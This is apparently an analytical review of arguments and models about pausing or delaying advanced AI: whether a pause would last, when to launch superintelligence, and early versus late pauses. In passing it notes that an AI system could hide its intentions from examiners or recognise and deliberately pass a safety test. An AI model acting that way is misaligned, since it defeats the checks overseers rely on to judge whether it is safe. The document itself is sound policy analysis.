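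If this undercounting means that rivals hold back more often than people realize, the compliance premise is more plausible than it looks. But in most of the forgotten cases nobody resumed the work, so a list of famous moratoria probably exaggerates how often people restart what they have stopped. This weakens the premise that a delay will end, but only to a limited extent, because many of the forgotten projects were too expensive or too horrible for anyone to want back, and no one had promised that the stop would be temporary.

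The projects that governments found easy to drop tended to have a single owner, years of work before any payoff and an unfriendly public. AI has several competing developers and earns money at every stage. These differences should make AI development harder to stop than a project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and easier to restart.

The stakes are also higher for an AI moratorium, because lifting it too early might kill everyone, whereas the risk with the supersonic ban was that people would be woken up at night. Officials would have much more reason to hesitate, but they would also face far more pressure from people who wanted the technology's benefits. None of the six cases comes close to showing whether the danger or the pressure would have more influence on their decision.

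### The case that an AI pause would last

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation. "Indefinite" here doesn't mean permanent.

Governments could reach this point unintentionally, by extending a temporary halt or by regulating AI so strictly that building it was legal but impractical. Barnett compares such regulation to that of nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990 even though companies are still allowed to build plants.

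Barnett's example of an extended halt is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close every reactor. The last ones shut in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and weakened it only in 2010. The moratorium returned the country to a policy that many voters had wanted for years. A temporary halt may therefore be most likely to become permanent where a strong movement already wants a ban. Such a movement exists for AI, as the bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence shows.

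Barnett also mentions the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 as one that governments later wrote into law, but omits that it collapsed first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb in history, and governments signed a treaty only after almost two more years of tests. For AI, the case is better evidence about whether rivals will comply with a pause than about whether a pause will become permanent.

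Barnett's best argument is that if governments require proof that a new AI system is safe before they allow a restart, they may never get it, because a system could hide its intentions from the people examining it. Barnett doubted that companies could meet this standard in decades, let alone six months. Officials would also know that an overhang was building, so each year of waiting could make them more reluctant to allow a restart.

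Some current proposals are open to this objection. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years. High confidence is a lower standard than proof, but two officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it met that standard. Governments might prefer to stop first and work out how to approve a restart later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) warns that if the stop can't hold for long, they could need that procedure soon.

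But Barnett also gives reasons to doubt that a pause could last for more than a few decades. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Any country that broke the ban might become enormously rich, and governments haven't managed to eliminate tax havens even though the reward for hosting one is much smaller. Barnett concludes that keeping AI paused for longer might take a global police state. The estimate of 10 to 50 percent therefore assumes governments strong enough to hold AI back for ten years and too cautious to allow it afterward. That is possible, but it is a more specific claim than "a pause would become permanent."

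### Whether investors would come back

A pause could also fail to end because nobody was willing to pay for a restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and on the mood of the markets, which the recent crisis around Jensen Huang was enough to frighten. In wolajacy's view, a pause would break that momentum, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress, and so "probably equals an AI winter," a long period when money and interest dry up.

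An AI winter can end, however. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it returned both times. If spending stopped growing after a pause and only the price of computing improved, at the rate Barnett gives, the computing power used for training would double about every two and a half years instead of every six months. Growth that would have taken five years would then take about 25, so the delay would be very long but not permanent.

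The calculation also leaves out better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, overall progress would continue at a little more than half its present pace even if spending stayed flat. They would probably improve more slowly in a winter, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. So wolajacy's conclusion requires investors to stay away for decades and algorithms to contribute little, and the second assumption looks doubtful.

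The kind of delay also matters. Investors might well leave if governments stop development completely with no end date, but they have less reason to leave if governments slow development, or pause training while letting companies keep selling the models they have.

Critics of delay sometimes warn of both a winter, in which companies largely stop investing, and an overhang, which would cause a jump in progress after the pause. Either is possible, but an overhang builds up only if companies keep investing during the pause, so a critic who expects investment to collapse should expect a smaller jump afterward.

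### Grace's case that people would restart

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace considers it unlikely that a halt to AI would last an extremely long time, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, nobody will forget about it. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

Grace adds that people who fear a permanent stop seem to trust themselves much more than they trust their successors. This is a good challenge, because the people deciding in twenty years would know more about AI than anyone does today, and they might have good reasons if they chose to keep waiting.

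But a technology can stay banned even when everyone remembers it, as supersonic flight over American land did for fifty years. Grace's argument assumes that the people who want to restart will have the power to do so, and that the institutions enforcing the stop won't have acquired an interest in continuing it. The first assumption is reasonable if countries are competing, because AI is so valuable, but less reasonable under a single international authority that didn't answer to anyone impatient to restart. Grace seems aware that it is hard to be so confident, and admits to possibly "missing something."

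### How each generation could postpone again

Bostrom describes how a delay could go on forever without anyone wanting it to. He compares the decision to launch superintelligence to getting into cold water. A swimmer on the edge sincerely intends to jump in, but not this minute, and feels the same way a minute later. People often give far more weight to an unpleasant moment when it is about to arrive than when it is further off. Officials might likewise decide "not today" when the launch date came, set a new date, and do the same when that one arrived.

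The same thing can happen even if every official is perfectly consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always about 45, and each would like to launch superintelligence in twenty years, when it will be safer and they will be old enough to need its medicine. Twenty years later they are ready, but a new group of 45-year-olds has replaced them and would rather wait another twenty years. Because this repeats with every new group, superintelligence is never launched, even though each group acts sensibly by its own standards.

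This depends on the people in charge being fairly young, healthy and mostly self-interested. Political leaders are often in their sixties or seventies, so they should be less patient than the example supposes. Congress's yearly renewal of the US clause on germline trials looks a little like Bostrom's mechanism, but the members who renew it object to the technology itself. Nobody has clearly observed supporters of a major technology repeatedly delaying it in this way.

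Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, since someone would eventually go first. He worries more about a single dominant country, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Supporters of delay therefore face a trade-off, because an agreement that stops more rivals leaves fewer who could force the delay to end.

A pause by one leading company carries the least risk of becoming permanent. Bostrom considers that outcome unlikely because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge this from ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom like to act on. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom expects it to be harder to lift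 if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatized the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. A worldwide, strictly enforced ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

### How much risk of permanence a delay can bear

For someone who takes the impersonal view, a permanent stop is a completely different matter from a long one. Bostrom's early argument implies that a delay of a thousand years would cost almost nothing compared with a small gain in safety. But if the good future depends on superintelligence, a stop that never ended would lose nearly all of it, just as a catastrophe would. The greatest acceptable chance that a delay becomes permanent is then:

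acceptable chance = gain in the chance of success ÷ chance of success after the delay

A delay that would raise the chance of a good future from 90 to 91 percent is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below about 1.1 percent. If it would raise the chance of a good future from 60 to 80 percent, which matches Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what a one-year pause could do, the limit is 25 percent. People who think civilization could flourish without superintelligence can accept a higher risk of a permanent delay.

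Barnett's figure of 10 to 50 percent can't go directly into this formula, because it covers restrictions that last eleven years as well as permanent ones. On the impersonal view, most of those outcomes would be harmless, and Grace's position is much easier to defend. On the person-affecting view, a long stop differs little from a permanent one, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and most of them would not outlive an AI moratorium as long as the supersonic ban.

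## Calculating how long a delay is worth having

Anyone who has estimated the danger, the pace of safety research and the harm done by waiting can calculate how long a delay should last. The answer depends heavily on those estimates. In a single table from Bostrom's 2026 paper, the best course ranges from launching superintelligence immediately to waiting 825 years or never launching it.

### Binder's rule

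Damon Binder published a simple rule for timing the launch in 2021, which both Bostrom and Gan cite. For superintelligence to turn out well, the world has to survive until somebody launches it, and then the launch has to succeed. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving that long by the background hazard, the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. If safety research makes progress, the same year raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as:

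yearly gain in the chance of success ÷ chance of success > background hazard

The time to launch is when the two sides become equal.

Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a year of research would remove a tenth of that risk. The chance of success would rise from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the background hazard at 0.1 percent a year, so the gain from waiting is 25 times the loss. If research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best delay is 29 years, when the risk is just under 1 percent. If the background hazard is instead 1 in 1,000 per century, Toby Ord's figure for nuclear war, the best delay is 73 years.

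The rule covers only the next year's progress. If researchers expect a breakthrough in five years, waiting for it may be worthwhile even if next year's progress alone wouldn't justify the delay.

Binder's rule also ignores people who die of ordinary causes before the launch, so it suits the impersonal view. For a living person who hopes that superintelligence will cure them, the relevant hazard is their own chance of dying before then. If that chance is 2.5 percent a year, waiting another year in the same example only breaks even.

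### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy whenever:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit falls to 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

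These limits don't show when to launch, because they leave out the possibility of launching later at a lower risk. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year, and finds the launch date that gives living people the most expected years of life:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best number of years to wait. If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch now.
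- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 20 percent a year makes r about 0.223.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 0.025, to match an average of 40 remaining years.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
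- ln is the natural logarithm.

In other words, people should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If success abolished death, m₁ would be zero and this would be Binder's rule with the death rate in place of the background hazard.

The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20 percent. The last column supposes that success adds only 20 years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch, if success gives 1,400 years | Wait, if success gives 1,400 years | Wait, if success gives 60 years |
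|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 11.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are worthwhile when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If a 20 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes one percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life, so waiting loses about twice as much as it gains. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, almost none is left to remove after the first year or so. If it falls by 20 percent a year, the first three years remove 4, 3.2 and 2.6 points, each enough to outweigh that year's deaths. The fourth would remove only 2 points, which is not enough.

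Raising the assumed 1,400 years would hardly change the result. Even if success made people immortal, the wait at 20 percent progress would shrink only from 3.2 years to 3.1. A smaller number matters much more, as the last column shows. If AI medicine cures diseases but doesn't stop aging, a delay of about a decade can be in the interest of people alive today.

### The death rate in the formula

A death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. By Bostrom's own count, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of the population. The 2.5 percent rate is higher because his formula assumes a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5 percent for people to have 40 years left on average. In reality, most people are at little risk for decades and then at high risk in old age.

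This makes short delays look much more harmful than they are. Whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die during that year, so the actual rate is better for the next few years. With m₀ at 0.76 percent, the best wait at 20 percent progress is about 8.5 years instead of 3.2. At 5 percent progress it is about 10.6 years, whereas under the original formula it is best to launch now. These figures are slightly too high because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, but correcting for this would shorten the waits by a year or two at most.

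People can also put their own estimates into the formula. Greenblatt guessed that a one-year pause would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 40 percent to 20. If each later year also halved the risk, the best wait would be 3.6 years with Bostrom's death rate. This calculation assumes that every AI takeover would kill everyone, which Greenblatt doesn't assume. Barnett puts the risk of extinction at about 4 percent. At that level, a delay makes sense only if the risk would fall by at least 44 percent a year with Bostrom's death rate, or 15 percent a year with the actual death rate. Barnett doubts that a year's pause would reduce the risk that much.

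### Discounting and caution

Bostrom then relaxes some of the simple model's assumptions. The table gives some of his results, all using his 2.5 percent death rate. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows before it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
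| Later years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little, so people have less reason to hurry and more reason to protect the decades they already expect. But if life after the launch is much better than life before it, discounting gives people more reason to hurry, because they want the improvement soon.

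The better life would be after a successful launch, the stronger the case for launching early, but only up to a point. At a 3 percent discount rate, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, people facing a risk above 34 percent should wait even if success would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of benefiting from it.

The last row accounts for most people's unwillingness to accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a figure from health economics, by which a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much. This lengthens the waits modestly.

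Calculations like these are easy to get wrong. Bostrom's table for the simple model gives a wait of 14.3 years when a 95 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, but his formula gives about 31. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Chad Jones's model to allow a pause for safety work. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had returned local optima, which are choices that are better only than the ones closest to them. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

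### Waiting until the system exists

Safety research has made steady progress so far, but Bostrom thinks progress would more likely come in a burst, a "safety windfall," as soon as developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but haven't yet deployed it. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, and use its abilities in their own work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first weeks or months, then 25 percent for about a year, then 5 or 10 percent for several years, and 2 percent after that.

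Suppose the fastest stage lasts three months and the next lasts a year. At these rates, a starting risk of 20 percent falls to 15 percent after the first stage and 11 percent after the second. The risk then falls by only 5 percent a year, and under the simple formula, waiting at that rate is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32 percent. It is therefore best to launch after 15 months. The same is true for a starting risk of 50 percent, which falls to 28 percent by then. Only a much higher starting risk changes the answer. A starting risk of 80 percent, for example, would take another six and a half years after those 15 months to fall to 32 percent.

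This explains why the best pause in Bostrom's more elaborate models often lasts months or a few years. The pause ends when research slows down, even if the remaining risk is more than one in four.

Bostrom also finds that speeding up before the system exists can be best, because it brings the windfall sooner. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, developers would normally have the system in five years, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

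The advice to rush and then pause depends on how likely developers are to actually stop at the end. They would have to hold back a finished system when it was most valuable and competitors might be a few months behind. If they rushed and then failed to pause, they would have given up the earlier years of research and gained nothing in return. If the risk would have fallen by 5 percent a year, skipping five of those years leaves it about 29 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom acknowledges that any one company's current lead is small, which limits how long it could pause alone.

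### What testing adds

In another model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its actual risk at the time.

Even a crude test like this is informative. Before any safety work, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50 percent to about 20, and two passes to about 12. One failure would raise it to about 80. The best plan is therefore to let the results decide the launch date rather than fix it in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios this means a short delay, typically a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous.

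The model assumes that an unsafe system cannot deliberately pass a test. If the system can recognize a test, a pass is weaker evidence than these numbers imply. Testing also has no value unless the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result, as Bostrom points out.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Many readers objected, as Häggström did, that the models count only the welfare of people alive today. Some said that this choice determines the answer in advance and the mathematics adds nothing. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view. He thinks it is worth working out what each part implies, as he did for future generations in "Astronomical Waste." He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone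 who might ever exist.

That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but a small change in the moral premise greatly alters the result. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, as one reader proposed. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the wait grows from 3.2 years to about 11, and the risk at launch falls from almost 10 percent to less than 2 percent. Quite a lot of people might accept that sacrifice, though few would accept an unlimited one.

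Another reader pointed out that the 97 percent limit does not distinguish between a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second deal monstrous, and the first seems worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the limit shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people care about how unequal the results would be. Those are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but also to doubt that life expectancy should decide the question.

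The models also leave out fates worse than death. In them, a failed launch only kills people, but a tyrant with a loyal superintelligence might keep people alive and miserable. If every failure were as bad as a successful launch is good, the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is no superintelligence would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

Some readers asked why Bostrom had said so little about other ways of saving the people who would die during a delay, such as freezing their bodies so that later medicine might revive them. He thinks today's methods have some chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone has signed up for them. He expects people would take up better anti-aging medicine more readily.

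Repeating the calculation every year would not postpone the launch forever, as one reader asked whether it might. The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. If the best wait is three years now, it would be shorter a year from now because the risk would be lower. Endless postponement is a danger only if safety research stalls or the people in charge keep lowering the risk they will accept.

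Bostrom doesn't recommend any of his dates as policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than no pause. For example, people who paused too early and saw nothing happen might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

Bostrom's formula requires a rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Gan treats safety productivity as unknown and asks what a regulator could still promise.

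As in Gan's overhang example, development starts with AI that automates software engineering and would take 18 months at full speed. One company represents the whole frontier. It divides a growing stock of computing power among its customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The regulator promises that the risk in any month will stay below about 5 percent, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up after that. The company therefore has at most 30 months to finish.

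Without any safety research, the hazard from use of the final model alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it has to be halved about 5.8 times. With every chip working on safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months (calculated from unrounded figures). Going slower or changing the order of the work can't reduce this minimum, because the company would still need to do the same amount of safety research.

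Thirty months is enough if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, no plan can keep both promises. A plan can still fail above that level, because chips used for safety research can't also be used to build the next model. The best plan Gan constructs needs safety research to be at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Under this plan, the company spends the first year only on safety research. It then carries out the development it would have done at full speed, which by then takes only an eighth of its computing power because its stock of chips has grown fourfold, and uses the rest for safety research.

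Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe at that lowest workable productivity is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in Gan's main scenario. But customers get no service for 30 months, so a company would find the plan very hard to accept. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of pure safety research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose 4 percent of the value of five years of service instead of 13 percent. Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore be very valuable even to people who care mainly about what AI can do for them.

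The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. If the risk were at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The total is much lower under Gan's plans only because the risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Whether to pause early or late

In Gan's model, the overhang of computing power makes an early pause worthwhile even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028, because the company keeps running its first, fairly safe model for an extra year. It later subtracts 0.201, because the company resumes with more computing power and spends about a quarter less time on the last steps, when each extra month of running its models carries the most risk.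 The chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points.

A later pause removes about as much risk but also adds more, because the company keeps a more dangerous model for a year. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and any pause that starts later raises the overall risk.

All of this saving comes from hurrying at the end, so it depends on Gan's assumption that haste doesn't make each advance more dangerous.

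If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, an early pause is far more valuable than a late one. A company that pauses for the first year and moves its research computing power to safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. Knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger in every later stage, while near the end less danger remains and the company would have to spend the pause running a much more dangerous model.

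This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause at the end. The disagreement is partly about whether a finished system is dangerous while it waits. In Bostrom's model, the system is harmless until developers launch it, so the only downsides of a late pause are ordinary deaths and delayed benefits. In Gan's model, the company is already using each system, and using the last one for a month at the level of safety reached under full-speed development would carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. The more confident someone is that developers can keep a very capable system safely locked up, the more they should favor Bostrom's advice over an early pause.

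They also differ about how well early lessons carry over. Gan tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half the early knowledge is useless by the end. The best time to start the pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing at that point leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start, so choosing the wrong month would matter much less than not pausing at all.

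### Where Gan's numbers come from

The inputs to Gan's model are judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the 12-month deadline all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the project's guess that a well-run system of safety checks would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40. Gan treats those checks as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that, to have the same effect, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of the risk from every later model. The model can't be used as evidence that a pause would work, because Gan built in the assumption that it would.

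Still, some conclusions don't depend much on the inputs. Extending the full-speed period from 18 months to 36 doesn't let the company keep both promises if safety research is half as productive as assumed. If the risk at full speed is only 5 or 10 percent and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity stays the same.

Gan's inputs also show that the delay worth having can be longer than the delay anyone could keep. A monthly risk reduction of 8.3 percent is about 64 percent a year. At that rate, with a starting risk of 75 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years. The comparison is rough because the two models treat risk differently, but this wait is more than three times the 12 months that the rival allows. On these numbers, a longer agreement with the rival would be very valuable even to someone who counts only people alive today.

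### Which premise changes the answer most

The table changes one premise at a time from a starting case. Binder's rule starts with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 percent. Bostrom's formula starts with a 20 percent risk that falls by 20 percent a year, with success giving 1,400 years of life. Gan's model starts with the minimum time needed for safety research at the assumed productivity.

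How fast safety research reduces the risk matters most for Binder's rule and Gan's model, although the background hazard matters nearly as much for Binder's. In Bostrom's formula, faster progress increases the gain from waiting but also finishes the safety work sooner, so the two effects partly cancel. His answer depends more on how many living people die during the wait and whether they would make any sacrifice for later generations. People who disagree about Bostrom's result should therefore discuss those questions first, while people who disagree about Gan's should look for evidence on how fast safety research reduces the risk. This comparison is only a guide, because a wider or narrower range for any premise would change its effect.

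| Model and starting result | Premise | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder: wait 29 years | Future capability | Risk falls by 50% or 1% a year | 7 or 79 years |
| Binder | Risk while waiting | Background hazard of 1% or 0.001% a year | 8 or 73 years |
| Binder | Danger | Starting risk of 10% or 50% | 22 or 38 years |
| Bostrom: wait 3.2 years | Future capability | Risk falls by 5% or 90% a year | 0 or 1.3 years |
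| Bostrom | Danger | Starting risk of 5% or 50% | 0 or 7.3 years |
| Bostrom | Cost | Success gives 60 years of life | 8.0 years |
| Bostrom | Cost | People die at the actual present rate | About 8.5 years |
| Bostrom | Principle | People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | About 11 years |
| Gan: at least 17.2 of 30 months | Future capability | Safety research twice or half as productive | 8.6 or 34.4 months |
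| Gan | Danger | Final model half or twice as dangerous | 14.2 or 20.1 months |
| Gan | Compliance | Rival needs 6 or 24 months to catch up | Still 17.2 months, but out of 24 or 42 |

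## Deciding when a delay starts, what it is for and what ends it

A one-year delay could start tomorrow or when a company is about to finish a superintelligence. Companies could spend the year on safety research or wait for it to pass. The delay could end on a fixed date or when somebody judges that the danger is low enough. People can argue for delay without settling these questions, but a law or treaty has to settle them, and each choice depends on the premises behind the argument.

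### Early or late

Many people who want to pause AI at some point don't want to do it yet. Katja Grace, who disagrees with them, lists their reasons in *AI pause the case for ASAP*. They think today's models aren't dangerous. If companies stop at the last possible moment, safety researchers will have the most advanced AI possible to help them. Society may tolerate only a few months of pausing, and using them now would be a waste. And if an early pause seems to have been unnecessary, the public may turn against AI safety work in general.

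Bostrom's "safety windfall" is one version of this point, applied to advanced AI. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can help with alignment. As Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040*, development pauses only in the mid-2030s, once AI can outperform the top human experts.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that a pause put off until AI reaches human level may never happen. AI that could do most jobs would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard to keep going. It could also speed up capabilities research, probably more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could then do work that used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to find secret projects. A company that planned to stop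 at the last minute would be under great pressure to convince itself that the danger was small. By then, AI might also have changed society so much that today's plans no longer worked.

The point about secret projects is the hardest to answer. A frightened government could overrule the lobbyists, but inspectors would still be no better at finding a project in a garage. Dickens does admit that politics could favor a late pause. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI took people's jobs, their anger might outweigh the industry's desire for profit.

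Grace adds that governments can't stop AI at a precise moment, and that having paused once would make it much easier to pause again. Some commenters on the post doubted this. One pointed out that after the coronavirus lockdowns, governments may find it harder to impose similar measures in the next pandemic. Another thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one. Others noted that the US government had recently restricted some new models at short notice, so it might be able to stop domestic development quickly in an emergency.

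Much of this disagreement is about how likely a late pause is. Suppose a late pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, as Greenblatt guessed for a year's pause, and an early one would cut it by 8. Planning for the late pause is then better if it is more than 40 percent as likely as the early one. Someone who thinks it half as likely should wait, but someone who thinks it a third as likely should try to pause now.

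### How governments could lose the ability to pause

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, examines how governments could lose the means to impose a late pause. It assumes that they would use a system like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which limits training and keeps most AI chips in monitored data centers.

Some of the obstacles Peter Barnett describes are political, and governments could overcome them later, such as by resisting lobbying from AI companies or accepting inspections they had refused. It would be harder to find chips that smugglers had scattered around the world, or to end society's dependence on AI. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model.

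Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, if governments limited training runs to a tenth of the computing power that would be dangerous today, that margin would disappear in seven months to two years.

A dangerous model would be an even bigger problem. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The weights of the top open models, the numbers learned in training, take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy survives, so governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

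Peter Barnett counts AI that can substantially speed up AI research as dangerous, because it could produce a more dangerous successor. But supporters of a late pause hope to use this same AI for safety research. By the time it exists, a pause may be much harder to enforce.

He also warns that nobody will be able to see a point of no return coming. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a company trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. That makes sense for precautions that sacrifice little, but it doesn't tell a government when to start a pause that sacrifices a lot. The same reasoning would have applied five years ago, and it will apply every year until the point of no return has passed.

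### Building the means to pause first

Peter Barnett recommends measures much weaker than a pause. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to check what chips are doing, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to rival governments.

Preparing now to slow or regulate AI later is a middle position between pausing now and waiting, and it has many supporters. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want an "option to buy time." *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments prepare to regulate AI rather than regulate it now or do nothing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a blunder but wants to prepare ways of slowing AI. He expects the speed of progress to alarm politicians, who may shut down a laboratory or two or ban new models if nobody has given them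 a better tool.

Preparing for a late pause can be very valuable even if it doesn't slow anything down today. If preparation raised the chance of a successful pause from 30 to 60 percent, and a successful pause would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, the preparation would cut the expected risk by six points.

The middle position has unstated premises too. It assumes that governments can build the tools in time, although methods of monitoring chips are still mostly prototypes. Dickens notes that by the time governments are ready to pause "as soon as possible," AI may already have reached human level. The position also assumes that somebody will recognize when to act. The AI Futures Project warns that before everyone agrees AI has passed one milestone, it may have passed a more dangerous one. Finally, the position assumes that officials will be willing to use the tools, but having them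 ready may make officials feel safe enough to wait a little longer. Writing the trigger into law in advance would help officials recognize when to act and be willing to do so, though a legislature could still change the law.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's staff agreed that aggressive pacing should start roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagreed about whether to start immediately. Their median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. On December 1, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. This is a smaller change than it seems, because for anyone who expects the milestone in 2027, starting immediately is hardly different from waiting for it.

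### Four rules for the interval

In its August post, the AI Futures Project proposes four rules that a government could impose on AI companies during a delay. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving toward rules that would work better but be harder to carry out.

The simplest rule is a halt, which the project regards as a stopgap. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training new ones. According to the project, the US government could order this today with very little preparation. Companies would keep their revenue because customers could go on using existing models. But companies might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would go on finding ways to run models with less computing power. A complete halt would also leave no computing power for safety research, so it does little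 to support the premise that people will be better able to make AI safe afterward.

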